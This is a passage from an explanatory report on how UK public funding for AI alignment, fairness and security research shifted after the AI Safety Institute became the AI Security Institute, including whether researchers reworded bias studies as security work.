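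Psychologists already run experiments like these, and some political scientists could join them. Staff described representative democracy as a special case of the same problem, in which less expert people oversee more expert ones.

The page's opening promise to "map and mitigate the biases" of human supervision could mislead a fairness researcher, because "biases" there means errors of judgement. The two subjects overlap, since raters who are prejudiced against a group could pass the prejudice on to a model, and staff included "moral blind spots" among the possible sources of error. A study of this could have made a plausible bid. But staff assumed that somebody could in principle establish how good each output is, whereas disputes about fairness are often about what the right answer would be.

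In one funded project close to this topic, John Duchi leads a Stanford team studying what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. A natural question is whose preferences the data represent, but Stanford MS&E does not mention differences between groups in its short description of the project.

Theorists who work on the mathematics of fairness could also have used their methods in the Alignment Project, on a subject other than fairness. They have had some success in analysing systems in which a small, well-understood structure calls on components that nobody fully understands. AISI hoped the same approach would show when people can trust tools for looking inside a model.

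### Whether the rename brought the money

At the launch, Peter Kyle said that alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". This is partly true. The 2023 plan covered loss of control, and the institute tested models' ability to act autonomously in 2024. But those tests were only meant to measure the danger, and the 2024 grants excluded research on models. Alignment became a named grant priority only in March 2025, with the Challenge Fund.

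The case for crediting the rename with the Alignment Project is weak, despite the timing. In his letter of 24 February 2025, Kyle still recognised risks from the models themselves, so alignment did not need a new name to stay within the remit. The programme also draws on older research, including debate, which dates from 2018, and economics from the early 1980s on the institute's reading list. The word "security" did not seem to matter much to partners either, since the Canadian and Australian institutes that joined still had "safety" in their names.

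American politics may have helped more. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding. If British ministers were anxious to avoid diverging from Washington, alignment was a politically safe subject by July 2025.

The rename may still have had some influence on the Alignment Project. The first of the fund's two main questions uses the phrase "collective security", which matches the institute's new language, and a security label may have made the budget easier to defend inside government. The £4.5m left over from the first grant scheme may also have gone to the project instead of to research on society, though nothing published shows this.

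### Company money and the choice of topics

Four of the backers are companies with a large commercial interest in AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced models. They might prefer to fund research on making powerful AI safe over research on whether anyone should build it, or on how governments should restrain its developers. The fund's two main questions fit that preference well. Governance research was eligible, but none of the six projects described above is about regulating companies.

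OpenAI has addressed part of this worry. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money allowed the institute to fund more projects that had already passed review, and did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The dates support this, since staff published the topics in July 2025 and full proposals were due in October, four months before OpenAI's contribution became public. At the average award, OpenAI's £5.6m would cover about 12 projects.

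But that answer covers only OpenAI and the first round. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start, and the UK AISI guidance allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Neither the government nor AISI said in its announcement whether any company had done so. A list of who paid for each project would make the concern much easier to test.

Companies also had less direct ways to influence the work. AISI suggested that applicants look for ideas in research lists from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. According to AISI, Sydney Levine, one of the seven advisers who guide the fund's research focus, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Winners keep the rights to their inventions but must grant the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. AISI did not tell applicants whether those others could include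 the companies.

The institute's own researchers seem to have shaped the topics more than any company did. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the introduction to the series on research areas, acknowledges that many of the questions are about debate and similar methods because staff and their collaborators had focused on those methods. Irving, the chief scientist, helped invent debate. Staff also deliberately chose areas that they thought the AI safety community underrated, which makes it less likely that they were trying to serve the leading companies.

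Bengio, who founded LawZero, is also one of the fund's advisers, so LawZero's grant raises a separate question about independence. AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision. The institute should still explain publicly how it kept his advisory role separate from the grant to his organisation.

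### No second round in 2026

In February 2026, both the government and AISI promised a second round for that summer. In March, AISI still expected one. By August, it had replaced the notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* with one saying that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason. Its move to the Cabinet Office in July may have disrupted its plans, but that is speculation.

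Academics therefore have no second call whose scope they could compare with the first. AISI expects to run further academic grant programmes but has not said what they will cover. The extra £120m for the institute in the October 2026 Budget could pay for one, although the Treasury did not promise any of it for university grants.

The change of plan was hardest on the 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded in the first round. They had spent weeks improving their proposals with an AISI staff member, and the institute had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise and reapply in a future round.

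## Public money outside the institute for fairness research and for security research

In February 2025, Kyle wrote that his department was handling bias and freedom of speech outside the institute. The main programme he named had stopped taking applications fourteen months earlier. He also cited AI assurance work, which has since produced one large contract for a national laboratory and, on the public evidence, no grants for academics. Fairness researchers could still apply to UKRI, a much larger funder than the institute, but they had to compete with researchers from every other subject. Security researchers had money set aside for their field both before and after the rename, although much of it went to organisations the government had already chosen.

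### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

DSIT launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023 to pay for new ways of dealing with bias and discrimination in AI systems. Innovate UK ran the competition. The winners received advice from two regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) set terms that suited social researchers well. Universities could lead projects costing up to £130,000, and the grant covered the whole cost. Applicants had to take a socio-technical approach, so a purely mathematical correction was not enough. They could, for example, involve the people affected by a system in auditing it, or study bias in the human decisions around it. They could also work on older kinds of AI, which was difficult under the institute's 2024 grants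 because those concentrated on the most advanced models.

But the scheme was small, offering up to £400,000 in total. Applications closed on 13 December 2023. Four of the 75 applicants won funding, according to The Open University (2024). That success rate of about 5% is lower than in either of the institute's schemes for which figures exist. DSIT's closing report, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), puts the final spending at over £465,000, or about £116,000 per project.

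Two of the winners were universities:

- The Open University examined its own system for predicting how students will do, which supports more than 200,000 of them. The team found gender and disability bias that varied from module to module.
- King's College London worked on a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. It performed worse for patients with short medical records, including younger people and emergency admissions. The team redesigned the model, and clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90% of test cases.
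- The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial text is positive or negative. It found no significant gap between texts about the Global North and the Global South, but adding a large number to a text could change the model's verdict.
- Coefficient Systems, a company, studied software that screens CVs, together with Bays Consulting.

The CV study resembles the careers advice experiment the institute ran in 2023. Coefficient's team wrote nearly identical CVs for four jobs, changed only the names, and asked nine language models to rank the candidates. They repeated this 200 times for each job and model. One model favoured women and black candidates for a human resources post, but men and Asian candidates for a senior software engineering post. An employer who checks such a tool on one kind of vacancy therefore cannot assume the result holds for another.

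DSIT concluded that all four projects had detected some bias. That is hard to reconcile with the Turing's main result, unless DSIT counts the model's erratic behaviour on real news as bias. The other three projects are better evidence that bias is common, though four systems are too few to show how common.

The organisers had required every Challenge project to finish by 31 March 2025. Kyle presented the Challenge as a current initiative five weeks before that date, when nobody could apply and the winners were close to finishing. The Challenge also addressed only half of the concern, because it did not cover freedom of speech.

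There is no sign of a second round. Innovate UK describes the competition as closed to new entrants, and in December 2025 DSIT called the findings "a strong foundation for future work" but did not announce any. The government's contract records show one related award, a £37,040 contract that DSIT (2025) awarded to King's College London without competition on 1 January 2025. It ended with the other projects in March and may explain part of the overspend on the original £400,000.

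Repeating the whole Challenge would have cost less than three of the institute's largest 2024 grants, so money alone is unlikely to explain why it was not repeated.

### AI assurance

AI assurance often involves independent audits, which can include tests for bias, so Kyle had some reason to mention it. But DSIT's assurance work has mainly aimed to create an industry, and a smaller part has supported academic research.

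The plans DSIT published before the rename included a website with guidance for firms, a roadmap for the market in independent audits, and joint research with the institute. None of these was a grant scheme for universities.

The first real prospect of grants came on 3 September 2025, when DSIT announced an £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and promised to open a first round of applications in spring 2026. The fund would support research, pilot projects and prototypes, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of government AI policies. An academic who developed methods for auditing AI could reasonably have started preparing a bid.

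Most of the money seems to have gone to a £10.5m Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. The government announced the centre in January 2026. Horton (2026) described it in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* as a central pillar of the fund, and NPL called it a cornerstone. DSIT (2026) awarded the contract directly to NPL, without an open competition. The contract runs for four years from 1 April 2026.

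If the £10.5m came out of the £11m, £500,000 was left for everyone else, about as much as the Fairness Innovation Challenge had cost. The government has not said that the money came from there, and the OECD still listed the fund as active in July 2026, but there is no public sign that the promised round opened.

Academics had a chance to influence the centre's work. Crick (2026) reported in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that NPL was asking for evidence on AI testing until 9 October 2026, partly to decide which problems to tackle first. A fairness researcher could have used the consultation to argue for better bias tests, but it paid nothing.

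Research on bias would have been an awkward fit for the fund in any case. DSIT wanted ways to deal with the risks of "high-capability AI systems", and the contract with NPL (DSIT, 2026) also emphasises highly capable AI. Research on older and simpler software would have been hard to fit in, as it was with the institute's 2024 grants.

### What UKRI still offered

UKRI remained the most realistic source of money for research on fairness or free expression, and the rename did not change what it could fund. Its councils run standing competitions in which academics choose their own topic. In 2025 the Economic and Social Research Council accepted proposals with a full economic cost of £350,000 to £1m, so even its smallest projects were larger than the institute's 2024 grants. A lawyer studying how platforms remove posts could apply there without mentioning security. UKRI had also given £31m to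 Responsible AI UK and £15.9m to Bridging Responsible AI Divides. In 2023 the institute had expected to build on both programmes, but by 2025 they had probably committed much of that money. Responsible AI UK's *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* lists projects including PHAWM, which develops ways for people without technical training to audit AI for harm, and PROBabLE Futures, on AI in policing and the courts.

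The newer money is larger but less clearly meant for fairness or security research. The UK government launched UKRI's £1.6bn AI strategy on 19 February 2026. *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, an announcement by SES, a group of universities in the south of England, lists responsible AI among the strategy's six priorities. The others include basic AI technology, skills, and the use of AI in research.

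Two awards made since then show that a general AI budget guarantees little for fairness research. UKRI is putting up to £60m into two university-led AI laboratories. Each gets about £8m at first, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs* presents the laboratories as a way to make AI cheaper, more reliable and easier to use, and reports that £2m per laboratory is set aside for at least ten doctoral students.

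In November, UKRI (2026) announced more than £39m for 20 Turing AI Fellows, nearly £2m each on average. Seventeen of the fellowships went to experts in other disciplines who will use AI in their own research. Neil Cummins, at the London School of Economics, will use it to read more than a million handwritten wills and study how people lived over several centuries. Social scientists can evidently win these fellowships, but fairness researchers usually study AI's effects on society, which his project does not.

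### Security research before the rename

The government had started to spend more on AI security before it renamed the institute. Pat McFadden, a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research on 25 November 2024, almost twelve weeks before the rename. Markson (2024) reported in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* that the laboratory would assess how AI affects national security. The institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, was one of the partners.

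The laboratory began with £8.22m of government money, Brian Sims reported in Security Matters magazine. That is nearly 18 times what DSIT spent on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and the government hoped industry would add more. The partners included GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute. The two university partners were Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

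The government announced a list of partners, with no call for applications, so academics elsewhere who wanted to work on AI security had no obvious way to apply for the £8.22m.

A few months earlier, the Alan Turing Institute had offered a more open route under its *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*. Researchers could apply until 2 September 2024 for £50,000 to £200,000 to fund an AI security project. Only UK universities and research institutes were eligible, and the Turing paid 100% of the full economic cost.

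The conditions reflected the Turing's government partners. Projects had to finish by 31 March 2025, and universities could only use researchers they already employed, because there was no time to recruit. Winners needed the programme's approval before publishing, though the Turing promised not to withhold it unreasonably. Some researchers could also expect a background check.

The Turing's call for AI security research explicitly invited work on bias. It covered how security measures affect fairness, and how to take equality and diversity into account when auditing AI systems. For example, a hospital might add random noise to its training data to protect patients' privacy. The noise makes the model slightly less accurate, and the loss may be greatest for a small ethnic group about which the model had little data. A team could have studied that problem as AI security research five months before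 the institute adopted the word "security" and ministers set bias aside. However, the Turing paid only for fairness research that touched on security.

### The Turing's turn to defence

The Turing depends heavily on public money, including a five-year, £100m EPSRC grant that began in 2024. In July 2025, five months after the rename, Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, that defence and national security should be at the core of its work. He also called for new leadership and said the government could review the Turing's longer-term funding the following year.

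In August, some of the staff took their objections to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the threat to the Turing's funding could lead to its collapse. They also accused its leaders of mismanaging money and allowing a toxic culture, so the complaint was about much more than defence. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down.

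The change could affect fairness and free-expression researchers more than the rename did. The Turing had won one of the four Fairness Innovation Challenge grants, and it led the disinformation project that the institute funded in 2024. Turing researchers had been able to work on both subjects with a national institute's long-term funding. If defence takes more of that funding, they will have to rely more on competitive grants.

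### The package of October 2026

The government announced the largest sums twenty months after the rename. Ahead of the Budget of 28 October 2026, it set out about £600m for AI, most of it for protection against health and security threats. The amounts in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) add up to £621m. Two-thirds of this, £415m, goes to biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute. The institute's share is £120m, with no promise of university grants. No item is for research on bias or freedom of speech.

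A new AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100m to improve the detection of biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200m more, mostly as credits for using their models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will work with academic institutions and recruit academics, but includes no way to apply for funding.

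An open competition is more likely in cyber security. The £60m National Cyber Shield, which will use AI to defend against attacks, includes a £25m challenge fund for "UK AI and cyber security innovators". HM Treasury did not say whether that includes universities. A separate £70m centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Social scientists may benefit most from an extra £23m for research on the economic impact of AI. The Treasury plans to spend £10m a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. If some of this goes through the AI Economics Institute, labour economists could bid for it, and perhaps so could sociologists and researchers who study discrimination in hiring.

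Much of the remaining money is for companies. It includes £60m for a fund that invests in British AI firms and another £60m for a scheme that buys research and development, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). The same government unit, Sovereign AI, is also behind the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, which is for start-ups.

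Universities can, however, lead bids to another of the unit's schemes. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026) covers up to 100% of eligible costs for projects that bring the applicant no commercial benefit. The unit hoped to follow it with up to £160m later in 2026, subject to approval. The programme's purpose is not fairness or security research, but academics can apply. The Treasury did not promise that any part of the October package would be open to them.

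### The two sides compared

| Field | Funding | Amount | Date | Access for universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £465,000 | Applications closed December 2023, projects ended March 2025 | Could lead, and two won |
| Fairness, in part | AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11m | Announced September 2025 | Open round promised for spring 2026, with no sign that it took place |
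| Fairness, in part | Responsible AI UK | £31m | From 2023 | Yes, through its own calls |
| Any | UKRI's AI strategy | £1.6bn | 2026 to 2030 | Yes, in competition with other AI research |
| Security | Turing call on AI security | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Applications closed September 2024 | UK universities and research institutes only |
| Security | Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22m at first | November 2024 | Oxford and Queen's Belfast as partners |
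| Security | Extra money for the AI Security Institute | £120m | October 2026 | No grants announced |
| Security | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m, plus company support | October 2026 | Collaboration, with no call announced |
| Security | National Cyber Shield challenge fund | £25m | October 2026 | Unclear |

The rename did not create the Laboratory for AI Security Research or the Turing's security call, both of which predate it. Nor did it end the Fairness Innovation Challenge, because the organisers had fixed the closing date in 2023. UKRI's standing competitions have their own rules, and expert reviewers assess the proposals.

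The case that the rename influenced the later decisions is fairly weak. DSIT's choice to direct assurance money towards highly capable AI resembles the institute's own priorities, and the institute was meant to work alongside the new fund. The rename may have led to that choice, or both may reflect the same officials' view of which risks mattered. Kyle's letter to the Turing probably resulted from the same policy as the rename. He had decided that publicly funded AI bodies should do more for national security, and he could have told the Turing so without renaming the institute.

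Having "security" in its name may also have helped the institute win its extra £120m in a Budget that put a lot of money into defence against AI threats. But the £120m is largely for testing and research that the institute already did under its old name.

Kyle's department neither renewed nor replaced the Challenge before the government broke up the department in July 2026. The rename should, if anything, have led to more spending on fairness, because Kyle had used the Challenge to explain why the institute did not need to work on bias.

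## How researchers described their work in security terms

After February 2025, academics who study bias had an obvious reason to present their work as security research, but there is almost no public evidence that they did. Direct evidence would be a research group describing similar work differently before and after the rename, an applicant admitting to rewording a bid, or a university research office advising staff to reword theirs. The institute-funded projects that sound most like reworded research date from 2024, so the rename cannot explain them. Two studies of American medical research give a better idea of how rewording affects a field.

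### What the public record contains

No applicant seems to have said publicly that they reworded a bid to suit the institute's new name. This is weak evidence that none did, because admitting it could make a funder doubt the project, and early drafts of applications stay private.

Research offices have published little advice on describing work in security terms. The University of Worcester's office posted two AI Safety Institute documents about the 2024 grants, the institute's answers to applicants and *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), without advice on wording. A notice at Cambridge repeated the institute's own description of the scheme. Both universities were advertising a call that closed before the rename. The funding directory Research Connect covered the Challenge Fund after the rename but listed the priorities in the institute's terms. Research managers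 would probably give this kind of advice in meetings or in comments on drafts, so its absence from public pages is only weak evidence that they didn't give it.

Nobody seems to have edited the titles of the 2024 awards to match the institute's new name. The AI Security Institute published them seven weeks after the rename, yet seven of the 20 titles contain "safe" or "safety" and only one contains "security". The institute also described the project on locating people from photographs as developing "sociotechnical solutions", a term from research on AI and society.

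One award holder mixed safety and security terms. Adel Bibi, who leads an Oxford project on AI agents that operate a computer, told the Oxford Robotics Institute that the team would assess the agents' safety, identify "attack surfaces" and work towards "certification and defense". These are ordinary terms in computer security, and an agent that can make bank transactions is an obvious target for criminals, so Bibi need not have borrowed the terms from the AI Security Institute.

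Bids reworded in security terms are more likely to have gone to the Challenge Fund, which opened after the rename. The UK government launched it as a way to "strengthen UK defences", so applicants could see what language ministers liked. If the institute published the winners, anyone could compare their projects with the abstracts of their earlier grants.

AISI encouraged some researchers to adapt old proposals. In its answers to applicants for the Alignment Project, it urged teams that had failed to win a 2024 grant to look for opportunities in the new scheme. Because the 2024 scheme had excluded work on models and the new one was mostly about them, many of those teams would have had to change their research as well as its description. AISI also accepted work on software or hardware security if applicants linked it to AI risks, so those who explained the link were following the rules rather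 than disguising their projects.

### The timing test

The two awards that look most like reframing were 2024 grants. Applications for those grants closed eleven weeks before ministers announced the new name, so the researchers could not have chosen their wording in response to it.

The Alan Turing Institute's project is titled "AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents: mitigating the risk of public disorder". In Intersec (2026), a security magazine, one of the project's researchers linked the topic to the riots that followed the Southport murders in the summer of 2024, before the call opened. The team also works at the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, as Horton reported, so security was already its subject. Both facts count against a sceptic's reading of the project as misinformation research in disguise. The team plans to study how terrorists might use chatbots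 to plan attacks, which would suit the AI Security Institute's new remit, but a security centre could easily have chosen the topic anyway.

The other award went to the Southampton-led project on working out where someone took a photograph. The team proposed it in 2024 as a study of privacy risks, although it could pass for surveillance research.

Applicants that year had good reasons to use security language, though they could also reasonably have written about societal risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported in *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme* that the government had announced the grants as research on protection against risks "such as deepfakes and cyberattacks". The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security call for proposals 2024* also offered money for AI security research under that name. When AISI opened its own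 call in October, it put more weight on society, and its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* described the field as dealing with the "broader societal risks" of AI in use.

The timing test covers only the teams' proposals, and the teams could have changed their language after winning funding. The Southampton team's language did not move towards security. In August 2025, Grainge and colleagues wrote that they saw risk "in sociotechnical terms" and argued that privacy protects individuals and also limits the power of those who develop and use technology suited to surveillance.

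The project's report, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide*, names the institute as the funder. It lists discriminatory policing among the immediate risks and warns of "chilling effects on freedoms of expression and assembly". So a team funded by the institute wrote about discrimination and free expression after the rename. However, the team already had its grant, so it risked less than a new applicant would have.

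### A constructed example: racial bias in a welfare-fraud model

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a model to score claims for likely fraud, and investigators look into the highest-scoring claims. The model flags 2 in every 100 honest claimants from the white majority and 5 in every 100 from an ethnic minority. A university team wants to study this gap, but bias is not among the institute's priorities, so the team considers three ways of rewriting the proposal.

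| Version | Question | Data | Method | Published scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: racial bias | Does the model wrongly flag honest people from some ethnic groups more often? | Scores, claimants' ethnicity, and investigations of a random sample of claims | Compare error rates between groups | None by name |
| Over-reliance on AI in public services | Do caseworkers follow AI advice when it is wrong? | Caseworkers' decisions on test files, and interviews | Give staff the same files with correct advice, wrong advice or none | The 2024 grants, and societal resilience in 2025 |
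| Safeguards that fail in some languages | Does the agency's chatbot block harmful requests less reliably in some languages? | Harmful requests, translated by fluent speakers | Compare refusal rates between languages | Safeguards in 2025, but not the 2024 grants |
| Criminal exploitation of errors | Can fraudsters use AI to write false claims that the model passes? | Invented claims and records of proven fraud | Attack a copy of the model and count the claims that get through | Criminal misuse in the 2025 agenda |

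The over-reliance version would have fitted the institute's interests both before and after the rename. In 2024, AISI staff described over-reliance as a problem that arises when many users trust AI too much and act on incorrect outputs. To show applicants how to set out a problem, the AI Safety Institute also published a sample about reliance on AI for legal and medical information. The team could have adapted that sample to benefits, but would probably have had to replace the scoring model with a language model that summarises claims for caseworkers, because the institute concentrated on the most advanced AI.

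This version loses the comparison of the model's error rates, but the team could still study race cheaply by giving caseworkers identical files with different names and testing whether they overrule a false accusation less often when the name suggests a minority claimant. The result would show how staff and software discriminate together, which may matter more to claimants than the software's score alone.

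The safeguards version keeps much less of the original study. It replaces ethnicity with language, although many people from ethnic minorities claim benefits in English. It also treats a person writing in Bengali as a possible attacker whom the chatbot fails to stop, whereas the minority claimant in the original study is the possible victim of a false accusation.

The team could correct some of this by adding harmless requests and measuring how often the chatbot wrongly refuses them in each language. The research agenda gives it a basis for doing so, because AI Security Institute staff asked there for safeguard tests that include "careful measurements of costs and user friction". A claimant who cannot get a clear answer in Bengali experiences such friction. But the study would still not show whether the fraud model accuses the wrong people.

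The criminal version needs another adjustment to fit the agenda, which defines criminal misuse as AI "being used to support or conduct a range of criminal activities". Fraudsters who simply guessed the model's blind spots would fall outside that definition. They would have to use AI themselves, perhaps to forge payslips, which would match one of the AI Security Institute's main concerns about crime, AI that generates realistic material in several media. The route to a grant was less clear because criminal misuse was not one of the Challenge Fund's four priorities, though AISI gave "AI misuse" as an example of research the fund could support.

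This version could make things worse for the people in the original study. The team would be looking for fraud that the model misses, and the agency might respond by flagging more claims. If that doubled the error rate for honest claimants in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 4 in 100 from the majority and 10 in 100 from the minority. The gap would grow from 3 in 100 to 6 in 100, and the team could still report success against fraud.

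### Rewording in American medical research

Researchers adapted their descriptions to funders long before the institute existed. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications* gives the example of geneticists who call their work "disease research" or suggest a use in cancer treatment when the connection is slight. Nanotechnology also had a reputation for relabelled work. Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* describes a seminar where social scientists asked its writer what would happen if the word "nano" began to doom grant applications. The writer's first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would relabel their work "yet again". That is an insider's impression, but two studies have examined rewording systematically.

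Both concern the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. In 2003, a Republican congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. A few months later, a congressional staff member mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of whom studied sexual behaviour or drug use. NIH reviewed the grants and cancelled none.

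For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers and sent a survey to all 162 people involved in the controversy. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of later NIH applications. One respondent explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

Most of those who changed their wording considered the change cosmetic. But 7% of respondents had reframed whole studies, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. One respondent switched from researching single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health in monogamous heterosexual marriages.

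The researchers told Kempner that NIH project officers often recommended removing controversial words. A few said that following the advice would have meant doing a different project. The institute's research sponsors, who help applicants refine their proposals, could unintentionally have the same effect.

Kempner's percentages probably overstate what to expect in Britain. Politicians or activists had singled out her respondents' own grants, while British ministers only announced a change of focus at one small funder. About half of the people she contacted did not reply, and those with the strongest feelings may have been the most likely to do so.

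In 2025, the pressure to reword came from NIH itself. According to a lawsuit quoted in *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026), NIH told officials to have "the DEI language removed" from awards that used diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) language but did not support DEI activities. The researchers compared the public summaries of 37,790 continuing awards in 2024 and 2025. Of the 5,461 summaries that had contained at least one of 235 terms NIH later screened for, 39.7% contained none a year later, compared with 0.08% over the previous year.

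The edits also distorted NIH's record of its spending, because NIH uses software to sort awards into categories by their text. Among projects in its minority health research category, 99.4% stayed there if their summary had not changed, but only 15.7% stayed if the summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The projects kept their funding even when NIH stopped counting them as minority health research.

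It is harder to tell whether the research changed too. Xie and colleagues checked the summaries against records kept for other purposes, such as clinical trial enrollment, and confirmed that many of the projects had involved the populations later removed from their summaries before 2025. Three reviewers, two of whom had also worked on the study, then compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named the population. In 49 of them, the aims concerning that population had been rewritten, so the edits often went beyond a few sensitive words. None of the researchers observed the projects directly, so some teams may have changed only the description of their work.

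### The case for and against rewording

The argument for rewording is that it lets research in a field continue until politics changes. A research group that loses its funding also loses its staff, and may need years to renegotiate access to an agency's records. If the benefits team won a grant to study over-reliance, it could keep its researchers and its agreement with the agency. The American evidence partly supports this argument, since the projects that Xie and colleagues followed kept their funding, and some of their trials were still listed as active.

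Rewording a proposal does not always work. Xie and colleagues found that NIH was 37.8 percentage points more likely to terminate awards naming sexual and gender minorities than other awards, after adjustment for the other listed terms, the NIH institute and the type of award. When a government objects to the people in a study, rewording the proposal offers little protection. British ministers never objected to the people being studied, so a reworded bid to the AI Security Institute had a better chance.

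The argument against describing research in security terms is that the research question may then leave out the people who are harmed. In the constructed example, only the original proposal requires the team to record claimants' ethnicity. A team funded for the safeguards or criminal version could finish its project without learning anything about false accusations. Experts told The Independent in 2025 that they were concerned about the loss of attention to bias, and the project would not address that concern. Ministers would receive evidence about chatbots or fraudsters and could still believe that the fraud model treated everyone alike.

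Some of Kempner's respondents also complained that rewording made innovative grants harder to find in NIH's database. In Britain, if fairness researchers win grants under headings such as over-reliance, a civil servant who counts grants by title will find no research on bias and may conclude that nobody wants to do it.

Rewording an application is easiest to defend when the team still collects data on the groups it set out to study and publishes the results for each group. The over-reliance project could do this at almost no extra cost by varying the names on its test files. Other researchers could then find evidence of discrimination in the results, even if the application never used the word.
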